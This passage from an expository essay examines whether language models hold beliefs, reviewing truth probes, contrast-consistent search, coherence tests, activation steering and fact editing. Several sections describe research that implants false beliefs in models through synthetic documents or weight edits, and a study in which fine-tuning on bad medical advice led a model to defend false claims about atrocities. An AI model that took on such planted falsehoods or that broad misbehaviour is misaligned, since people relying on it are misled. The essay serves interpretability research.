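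That exception is important because researchers who write the false text themselves know exactly which falsehoods the model has reason to believe. They can therefore test reasonableness most easily in the cases where accuracy gives the wrong result. The argument from success is also weaker in these cases. A model trained to predict text that puts Paris in Japan will succeed by representing Paris as being in Japan. True beliefs explain its success at prediction only to the extent that the text is true.

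Researchers can get around part of the problem by fitting a probe to ordinary facts that they expect the model to get right, then applying it to falsehoods they have taught the model. They can check the probe's accuracy on the ordinary facts, so the planted beliefs don't have to be true. Slocum and colleagues used this approach for implanted claims like the one about cake temperatures. They also told the model that its training had included false facts and encouraged it to scrutinise its beliefs. This lowered scores more for claims they had only stated in the prompt than for claims they had implanted through training. A planted falsehood can therefore withstand some scrutiny, as we would expect of a belief.

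*Social Priors* fixed its truth direction before fine-tuning the model on different descriptions of its world, then compared how each version scored claims about its own world and about three others. The direction still separated true ordinary statements from false ones, with an AUC of at least 0.94 in all 15 models tested. Negating the claims lowered the scores for a model's own world and raised those for the other three in all 12 testable cases. If the probe had detected only familiar subject matter, negation should have made little difference.

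Training can also change the scores of falsehoods it wasn't meant to teach. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, researchers trained a Llama model on bad medical advice, which led it to misbehave in other areas too. Its scores for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When challenged, the model defended 56% of the false claims the researchers tested.

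All of these experiments depend on the model still being right about most things, because otherwise the researchers would have no ordinary facts on which to fit the probe. If every sentence in the training text were false, they could fit a probe to labels based on what the text said, but they could not tell from its accuracy whether it read what the model took to be true or only what the text had said. It seems likely that such a model could still have beliefs, although Davidson would probably deny that a believer could be wrong about everything. We would probably need to look at what the model did with its beliefs to find out what they were.

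## Consistency across related sentences and across subjects

Someone who believes that Paris is in Japan should reject the claim that Paris is not in Japan. We can check whether a model's states are consistent in this way without knowing where Paris is, so this test works for deceived models and for unsettled questions where we have no labels to measure accuracy.

Herrmann and Levinstein's second condition, coherence, requires the decoded states to be consistent across negation, conjunction and rewording. Their third, uniformity, requires one decoding scheme to work for every subject, so a scheme that works for statements about cities must also work for statements about chemistry.

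### What coherence requires of credences

If the decoded states are credences, coherence means obeying the axioms of probability. Credences must lie between 0 and 1, and a claim that is certain must get 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of the credences in each. Paris is certainly either in France or not in France, and it can't be both, so the two credences must add up to 1. A model with a credence of 0.9 in "Paris is in France" and 0.4 in "Paris is not in France" breaks the axioms, because they add up to 1.3.

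Frank Ramsey's betting argument shows why this is a fault. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) applies it to language models. If a credence is the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 when a claim is true, the model would pay 90p for a ticket on one claim and 40p for a ticket on the other. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model loses 30p whichever claim is true.

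The axioms also forbid a higher credence in "Paris is in France and copper conducts electricity" than in either half. If credences attach to propositions, two sentences that express the same proposition must get the same credence.

A probe can break these rules even if the model doesn't. Suppose it gives a sentence a score of 2.2 and its negation a score of −0.4. The logistic function converts these scores to 0.90 and 0.40, which add up to 1.30 instead of 1. If a researcher lowers the probe's offset by 0.9, the scores become 1.3 and −1.3, and the outputs become 0.79 and 0.21, which add up to 1. Changing the offset can always repair a single pair, so one incoherent pair is weak evidence about the model. If hundreds of pairs each need a different offset, no single offset will repair them all, and the fault probably lies in the direction or in the model.

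### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues used coherence to search for beliefs, with a method they called contrast-consistent search. They thought that truth has a logical structure that few other network features would share, so a probe that looked for this structure might find truth without labels.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that answers "Yes" (x+) and another that answers "No" (x−), and recorded the model's activation for each. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the answer word. They then trained a linear probe p to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

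[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the outputs is close to 0. The total loss is zero only when one output is 1 and the other is 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The incoherent pair 0.9 and 0.4 also has a loss of 0.25, with 0.09 from the first term and 0.16 from the second.

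Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The method also transferred well between tasks. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, which is some evidence of uniformity across subjects.

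In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, because models behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the model knew better than it answered.

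The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the outputs 1 and 0 leaves the loss at zero. Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They point out that conjunctions could identify the true end without labels. Joining a true claim to a false one with "and" produces a false claim, so the end where these conjunctions fall must be the false one.

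### Coherent probes that ignore the truth

A probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For example, it could output 1 for "Yes" if the question mentions an animal and 1 for "No" if it doesn't.

| Question | Right answer | Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
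| Is Paris in Japan? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe's outputs for a statement and its negation are perfectly consistent, but half its answers are wrong. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the same construction works for any feature that divides questions into two groups. The construction sets p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h, where h is 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)², which is 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the outputs is always 0.

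They also proved that we can change a probe's answer to any question without changing its loss, by subtracting each output from 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", but their sum still differs from 1 by 0.1. This second proof uses a corrected version of the loss that treats high and low outputs alike.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can detect animals only if the activations have a suitable direction, and training might still tend to produce probes that detect truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Their prompts asked whether film reviews were positive, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each. They trained probes that differed only in their random starting values. The probes' accuracy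 on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

In a more realistic version, the prompt said what someone called Alice thought of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of classifying the review. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer. That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the final question. Earlier in the prompt she had sorted texts by topic and got only companies wrong, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes predicted that she would get companies wrong again.

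Contrast-consistent search removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the answer word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method then implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The coherence requirement seems to have contributed little. Burns and colleagues also tried using the direction along which the paired activations differ most, without requiring coherence, and it averaged 70.1% accuracy, only about one point below contrast-consistent search.

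A stricter coherence test wouldn't solve the problem, because coherence can rule out candidates for the model's beliefs but can't choose between the coherent ones that remain. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to mark 20 logically independent claims true or false, and each extends without contradiction to all the claims' negations and conjunctions. Only one matches the truth, and another might match what a flat-earther thinks. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many such points of view, because representing what different political groups or famous people believe helps a model predict what they write.

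### A truth direction and a direction that reverses

Probes trained on affirmative sentences did worse than chance on negated ones in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained how this can happen even if a model has a general truth direction. They approximated each activation as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true among affirmative sentences and from true to false among negated ones. It therefore registers whether the sentence would be true if we deleted "not".

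In the imaginary model with two-entry activations, true sentences averaged (0.4, 0.3) and false ones (−0.4, −0.3). Suppose all those sentences were affirmative, and that μ = (0, 0), t_G = (0, 0.3) and t_P = (0.4, 0).

| Type of sentence | Example | Average activation | Score on (0.8, 0.6) | Score on (0, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | Paris is in France | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.18 |
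| False, affirmative | Paris is in Japan | (−0.4, −0.3) | −0.50 | −0.18 |
| True, negated | Paris is not in Japan | (−0.4, 0.3) | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| False, negated | Paris is not in France | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.14 | −0.18 |

If a researcher uses only affirmative sentences and subtracts the average for false ones from the average for true ones, she gets (0.8, 0.6), which mixes the two directions. It separates true from false affirmative sentences well but ranks false negated sentences above true ones. If she uses equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, true sentences average (0, 0.3) and false ones (0, −0.3). The part that reverses under negation cancels out, and the resulting direction, (0, 0.6), correctly separates true from false sentences of both kinds.

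The mixed direction fails here because t_P is longer than t_G. If t_G were longer, a probe trained on the same affirmative sentences would also work on negations, though with a smaller margin. So whether a probe transfers depends on the model as well as the training data.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The general direction classified affirmative and negated sentences accurately. The reversing direction was accurate on affirmative sentences and almost always wrong on negated ones. Only the general direction separated true from false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two". They found the same pair of directions in other models, including Gemma 7B. In the Llama test, they centred each topic on its own average first, so the results show that one direction worked across topics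 but not that a single offset would, which a fully uniform scheme would also need.

Only the general direction could mark belief. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both score high on the reversing direction, so if those scores marked belief, the model would believe both.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that the problem with negation shrinks in more capable models. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about each of six topics and tested them on negations of the same sentences. The probes transferred on no topics for Llama 2 7B, on four for Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the models more than from the probes. But they counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, so a probe could pass while doing barely better than guessing.

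Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple sentences and tested them on sentences joined by "and" or "or". For the 8-billion-parameter model, every probe met the same low threshold, and on three topics the probes did noticeably better on "and" sentences than on "or" sentences. When the model's weights were replaced with random numbers, probes for simple sentences had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes had therefore detected something the model learned in training.

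These tests compare scores with the right answers, so they measure accuracy on complicated sentences. To test coherence, we have to compare the decoded states with one another. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and rejects "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is coherent, but it gets both sentences wrong. A probe could also rank every true sentence above every false one while giving some conjunctions higher credences than their parts, which is incoherent.

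In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) did this for contrast-consistent search on 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful claims with safe ones, added "Yes" or "No" to each, and calculated a "contradiction index", which is the product of the two "Yes" outputs plus the product of the two "No" outputs. If a probe's "Yes" outputs are 0.85 for a claim and 0.88 for its opposite, and its "No" outputs are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. With "Yes" outputs of 0.92 and 0.14, it falls to 0.20. Results were more consistent for larger models and more stable for instruction-tuned ones.

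The index also penalises uncertainty. Credences of 0.5 in a claim and in its negation are coherent, yet they give an index of 0.5. A consistent probe might also be tracking harmfulness instead of truth, because the safe claim in each pair is the socially acceptable one. Sadiekh and colleagues did test whether the word "not" mattered, by replacing it with the meaningless string "ttt". Consistency fell in the models that had separated the claims well.

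A single direction running from false to true may also be too simple to capture negation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" and found that, on average across 16 models, they were not exact opposites. A low score on a truth direction may therefore mean only that the model doesn't take a sentence to be true, which is weaker than taking it to be false. Similarly, a person who has never heard of Bissau neither believes nor disbelieves that it is a capital.

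### How scores respond to context

Beliefs should also fit newly learned information. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested this by putting a premise before the sentence to be judged. One prompt paired the picture description "Four children are playing in some water" with the claim that the children are wet. Other versions labeled the description incorrect or replaced it with an unrelated description or random characters.

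The probes' probabilities mostly moved in the right direction when premises were added. On school science questions, a probe for Llama 2 7B gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones, although its training data contained no premises. But on average, an unrelated premise changed the probability 0.9 times as much as the relevant premise, and random characters changed it slightly more than the relevant premise did. Training on examples with premises reduced both effects to a little over half that of the relevant premise.

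A model could coherently treat a premise that the prompt labels incorrect in two ways. It could accept the label, in which case a supporting premise should no longer raise the probability of the conclusion, or it could ignore the label and rely on its own assessment of the premise. With the picture descriptions, a similar probe did neither. It gave supported claims an average of 0.67 when the prompt labeled the description correct and 0.71 when the prompt labeled it incorrect. Being told that the description "children are playing in water" is incorrect is no reason to think the children are wet. The probe may have been responding to the mention of water, much as the reversing direction responds to a sentence with the "not" left out.

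The researchers also intervened on premises in Llama 2 13B. They shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards the false end of each probe's direction, then measured the conclusion's score on the same direction. Conclusions that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and conclusions that contradicted it became more probable. The premise and conclusion scores therefore agree partly because of the model's own processing, not just by coincidence. The effect was modest, and the researchers measured it with a probe score rather than the model's written output.

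### Coherent confidence in answers

Matta and colleagues examined models' answers instead of their activations, using a set of tests they call CoherenceBench. They measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways: they asked it how confident it was, they read off the probability it gave to "true" when asked to check an answer, and they sampled 16 answers to each question and counted how many agreed.

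The model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 1. This made it look coherent about conjunctions, because 1 × 1 = 1. But its stated confidence was also close to 1 for rival answers to the same question. Those confidences should have added up to 1, and their sum was off by 5.06 on average.

Sampling gave more informative results. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as asking where the author of a certain book was born. They compared the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone, given the right author. The second step alone should be easier, but the model was less confident on it 31% of the time.

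Some of these cases may be coherent. Suppose the model assigns high probability to the false claim that Mary wrote the book and to the true claim that Mary was born in Leeds. When asked where the book's author was born, it may answer "Leeds" with 90% confidence. If we tell it that Anna wrote the book, it may be only 40% confident about Anna's birthplace. The model was mistaken about the author, but its credences don't conflict, because the two answers concern different people.

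Matta and colleagues recognise that the share of sampled answers that agree may not be the model's credence, so a violation could come from the model or from the measure. They propose attributing a violation to the model's beliefs only if the measure stays stable when questions are reworded. The 31% is hard to interpret by that rule, because rewording a question changed the sampled confidence by an average of 0.16.

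### How much coherence a believer needs

People are incoherent too, as Hullman's speaker argued. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been active in social causes as a student. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. David Lewis reported that he had once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. We would still say that Lewis had beliefs about Princeton, even though they were inconsistent.

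No finite thinker can be perfectly coherent. The probability axioms require a credence of 1 in "4,097 × 8,191 = 33,558,527" even from someone who hasn't done the multiplication. Some apparent incoherence is also reasonable. An author who is 99% confident in each of 300 independent claims should be only about 5% confident that they are all true. If we count every credence above 0.5 as a belief, she believes each claim and disbelieves their conjunction, even though her credences are coherent. A researcher who converts a probe's outputs into "true" and "false" before testing conjunctions will find such contradictions in a coherent model.

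So the condition should be weaker than the axioms. McCarthy asked only that a machine's beliefs include obvious consequences of one another, and we could add that a believer should tend to repair contradictions it notices. Lewis, for example, changed his mind about the street and the railway when he considered his three beliefs together. We can look for a similar tendency in models by letting them reason before they answer. When Matta and colleagues told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step, its average error on conjunctions fell from 0.24 to 0.14.

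The same instruction hardly changed the model's sensitivity to rewording, which went from 0.50 to 0.49. This sensitivity is a more serious failing than misjudging a conjunction, because a state that changes greatly whenever we rephrase the sentence looks more like a reaction to the words than an attitude to a proposition. People are sensitive to wording too, but if someone agreed that Paris is in France and had no idea whether France contains Paris, we would doubt that she had understood the question.

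The comparison with people also assumes that the incoherence is in the model. A probe's outputs may instead conflict because the probe is measuring something other than belief, and human fallibility is no reason to excuse a measurement error.

### Whether uniformity belongs to the believer

Uniformity is useful because it lets us fit one scheme to subjects where we know the answers, such as cities and chemical elements, and apply it to subjects where we don't. If each subject needs its own scheme, we need labels for each one, and can use the probe only on matters we have already settled.

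Herrmann and Levinstein say openly that they want their conditions to pick out states that play a belief-like role in the model and are also useful to the people who study it. A state that played this role but was hard to interpret or measure would not meet their standard. The standard is sensible for measurement, but it would be an odd theory of belief. If Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, stored his opinions about football and taxes in different formats, he would still have both sets of opinions, even if this made them harder to identify from a brain scan.

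A better reason to require uniformity is that it limits the researcher's freedom. Suppose she has 100 subjects and may decide separately for each one which end of the direction means "true". She can then choose from 2¹⁰⁰ schemes and pick the one that makes the model right more often than not on every subject. If she could choose separately for every sentence, she could attribute any beliefs she liked to the model. Requiring a single scheme makes accuracy and coherence harder to achieve by chance, so they are stronger evidence of belief.

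The evidence for uniformity is mixed and seems to depend on the model. The general direction that Bürger and colleagues found worked on topics they had left out of training. But in Llama 2 7B, Bao and colleagues found a clear separation between true and false sentences only for Spanish translations. The model might have represented truth about animals in a way that their measure of separation missed, so this result doesn't establish that it had beliefs about Spanish and none about animals.

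A believer must be able to combine her beliefs about different subjects. To plan a journey, for example, she has to combine what she knows about geography and train times. A network could do this with a shared truth direction, or with later layers that can process several formats. We could test for this ability with conjunctions that cross subjects, such as "Paris is in France and copper conducts electricity". Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues joined only sentences on the same topic, so a model could have passed their tests even if it kept different subjects entirely separate.

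## Whether the model uses what the direction encodes

A model could pass every test of accuracy, coherence and uniformity without using the states we decode from it. The two-entry model, for example, did not use its truth score. Real networks may also contain unused information, because by-products of one computation can remain in the residual stream that later layers receive. A probe will find these by-products as easily as it finds information the model depends on.

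Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition, use, requires that the model tend to rely on the decoded state to compute its output. The state must also play a role appropriate for belief. If raising the truth score only made a model write longer sentences, the model would be using the score, but not as a belief.

Azaria and Mitchell expected models to keep track of truth because it helps them predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) supports this with an experiment on a very small, one-layer transformer. Its training data tended to place true statements alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, and more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions of later text. But a model could use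 a truth direction to estimate how reliable a text is without ever using it for other tasks, such as planning a journey.

### The umbrella example

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use condition with an imaginary experiment. A user tells a model that it is raining, that she is leaving the house and doesn't want to get wet, and that she could bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella because it will keep her dry. The experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the truth direction towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it gives at least temporary protection, this is evidence that the model was using the truth score.

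In picking the newspaper, the model has stopped relying on one claim about umbrellas but still takes into account that paper gives some shelter, an apple gives none and the user wants to stay dry. If the intervention had simply damaged the model, it might have recommended the apple or produced nonsense. In another example, a user who wants to save money is choosing between record players that cost $50 and $75. After the experimenter pushes "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, the model recommends the $75 one on the grounds that it is cheaper. So a drop in performance is weak evidence that the model uses what the direction encodes, unless the model fails in the way the false belief would explain.

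The umbrella experiment is difficult to run because the user's message doesn't contain the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry", so there is no activation for that sentence that an experimenter could push while the model answers. If she added the sentence to the message, she would be testing whether the model relies on a claim it has just read. Pushing the activations for the user's own words might instead make the model doubt that it is raining. To test what the model already believed about umbrellas, she would have to find where that information enters the computation, or change the weights.

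Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss the difficulty of knowing what to predict. If we edit a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should start to predict "is" instead of "are" as the next word. Beliefs rarely allow such a simple prediction because, as Chisholm pointed out, what a believer does also depends on what she wants.

### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

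Marks and Tegmark ran an early and influential test of whether a model uses what a direction encodes. They studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. They used simple claims that the models were very likely to understand, about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative sizes of numbers. They also wrote negations of the first two kinds, and joined pairs of city sentences with "and" or "or". They ran further tests on larger and messier collections of claims from earlier research.

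True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a probe might have been detecting probability. To check this, Marks and Tegmark added 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text whose last word was either the most likely or the hundredth most likely according to a Llama model. The negated sentences also helped separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 for the Spanish translations but −0.89 for their negations.

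Marks and Tegmark then looked for the activations that influenced the model's verdicts. They gave the model a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for it to judge. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from this run into the first one, one position and layer at a time. Copying pushed the verdict towards "TRUE" at three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. The activations over the name probably identified the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encoded the answer, so they looked for truth in the activations at the end of the statement.

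They found directions there both by subtracting averages and by logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier. The directions transferred well between topics in the two larger models. With either method, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverged.

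For the interventions, the prompt again contained two labelled examples, such as the false claim that "fruta" means "goat", followed by a new claim about a Spanish word. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations at the end of a false claim, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. They scaled it so that, as far as the probe could tell, adding it once turned the average false statement into the average true one. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many claims, the effect of adding the direction to false claims is

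(D after the intervention − D for false claims) / (D for true claims − D for false claims).

If D is normally 0.6 for true claims and −0.6 for false ones, and the intervention raises the false claims to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labeled false claims true as confidently as it normally labels true ones. Some results for the 13-billion-parameter model follow, with the effect on false claims first and the effect on true claims second.

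| Text used to find the direction | Difference of averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, every direction derived from true and false statements worked fairly well, with effects of 0.54 to 0.81 on false claims and 0.89 to 1.03 on true ones.

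The two methods classified the Spanish translations about equally well, so a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its direction would change the verdict. This can happen in the two-entry model, where true sentences average (0.4, 0.3) and false ones average (−0.4, −0.3). A probe that reads only the second entry classifies both averages correctly. Suppose the later layers base their verdict on the first entry alone. Adding (0, 0.6) to a false sentence's activation makes this probe classify it as true but doesn't change the verdict. Adding the difference of the averages, (0.8, 0.6), changes both entries and flips the verdict.

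The same example suggests caution about the large effects. The difference between two averages includes everything that differs, on average, between the two sets of sentences. Adding it will therefore shift whatever the model relies on, even if that is only something correlated with truth. This is a practical concern, because in the last row of the table a direction from text that was neither true nor false had an effect of 0.70. Marks and Tegmark thought the close link between truth and probability in the Spanish test sentences might explain this effect, but left the question open.

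### What a flipped verdict shows

The flipped verdicts are evidence that the model uses something these directions encode. A direction found from sentences about cities changed the model's verdicts on Spanish words, so it can't be specific to geography. It also can't encode only a readiness to answer "TRUE", because Marks and Tegmark found it by running the models on plain statements, without asking for a verdict.

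However, they asked the model for a verdict when they intervened, which may have affected what it computed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that instructing a model to assess correctness significantly changes the geometry of its truth directions and how well probes generalise. A model may compute whether a statement is true only when asked to.

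A belief also affects more than whether a model calls a statement true. If a model takes "fruta" to mean "goat", it should mistranslate a menu, predict meat in a recipe for "ensalada de fruta", and warn a vegetarian not to order the dish. If an intervention changed the model's true-or-false answer but none of these other behaviors, it would have reached the part of the network that labels statements, but we would have learned little about what the model relies on for other tasks.

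Later experiments show that a direction can affect a model's output, but not in the way a belief should. Ying and colleagues separated directions that were specific to one kind of truth from a general direction that worked across all of them, then added each to a model's activations. Most of the specific directions made the model more truthful, but the general one made it less truthful. On the questions where the model was already most confident of the right answer, the specific directions raised a measure of how well it told right answers from wrong ones by about 0.10, and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. Pushing a belief towards the truth shouldn't make its holder less truthful, so either the model doesn't use the general direction to represent truth, or adding it this way disturbs something else.

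One way to detect such disturbances is to compare steering's effect on words that should become more likely with its effect on words that shouldn't. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* makes this comparison by steering a model just before it completes a statement. Suppose steering at the end of "Paris is in" raises the log-probability of "France" by 0.5. If it also raises the log-probability of random words by 0.4, only 0.1 of the increase for "France" is related to truth.

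### Implanted facts and depth of belief

Slocum and colleagues tested far more of what a belief should affect by implanting false claims in models and then giving the models practical tasks. They define the depth of a belief by how closely it resembles the knowledge a model acquired in its original training, and they measure it in three ways: whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally as it represents genuine knowledge.

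Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were invented news events, set either before the model's training data ended (the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join a new league in 2022) or afterward (Indonesia withdrew its application to the BRICS group in January 2025).

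Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting these claims. The simplest was a prompt, chosen from 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, which makes small, targeted changes to the weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, that presented the claim as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

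Three tasks tested whether a model applied the claim about cakes: writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had received the claim in a prompt or through documents generally used it in such tasks, except when the claim was blatantly false. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest.

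In one test, another model argued against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Slocum and colleagues also implanted six claims in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Having it think critically for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly changed its acceptance of them.

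Except on the most blatant falsehoods, an ordinary truth probe classified the false claims as true in both prompted models and document-trained models, so it missed a difference between them that a short argument exposed. Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 topics they had left alone, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to identify the falsehood in the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the invented news from after the training data ended and three of the five invented news items from before it. The later news was the easiest to pass off as genuine, because the model had no earlier knowledge that could contradict it and often treated it as plausible before any training on it.

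Detecting a falsehood in this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. One of the stricter probes relied partly on whether text seemed normal or surprising, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The behavioural evidence is sometimes just as hard to interpret. The model with the false law of gravity used an inverse cube when it solved physics problems, but identified that law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We might say that a physics student who did this half believed the law.

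These results are good evidence that training can produce states with many of the effects of belief, but weaker evidence about truth directions. Training on 40,000 documents changes many things in a network, and separate changes could raise the probe's score and alter the oven code. To test whether the two are connected, a researcher would have to lower the score in the trained model and see whether the code went back to 350°F.

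### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

Targeted editing is based on the assumption that the way to change what a model believes is to find where it stores the fact and rewrite it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model predicts "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embedding of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher restores the original activations at one token position in a few neighbouring layers and leaves the rest noisy. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers seem to carry the fact.

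They then edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer. They measured success as the rise in the wrong answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Editing worked no better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason is that the edits rarely failed, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But this success also counts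 against the natural assumption that a fact must be edited where it is stored, since many facts seemed to be stored well away from the layers where edits succeeded.

The mismatch may arise because the residual stream is a running total, so an edit at one layer can outweigh the contribution of another without removing it. Changing a model's answer by adding a vector at layer 15 shows that later layers respond to that vector, but not that the model normally stores its belief at layer 15 or uses that direction to reach its answer.

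A high score for an edit is also weak evidence of belief. The score measures one answer to one prompt, and Hase and colleagues used separate scores for reworded prompts and for similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. AlphaEdit is a newer method than ROME, but results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that even a good edit of this kind may leave most of a claim's implications unchanged.

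### Steering as a change in prior odds

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayes's theorem to predict how far steering will move a model's answers. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under the theorem, the odds after seeing evidence are the prior odds (the odds before seeing it) multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt act as evidence and that steering changes the prior odds.

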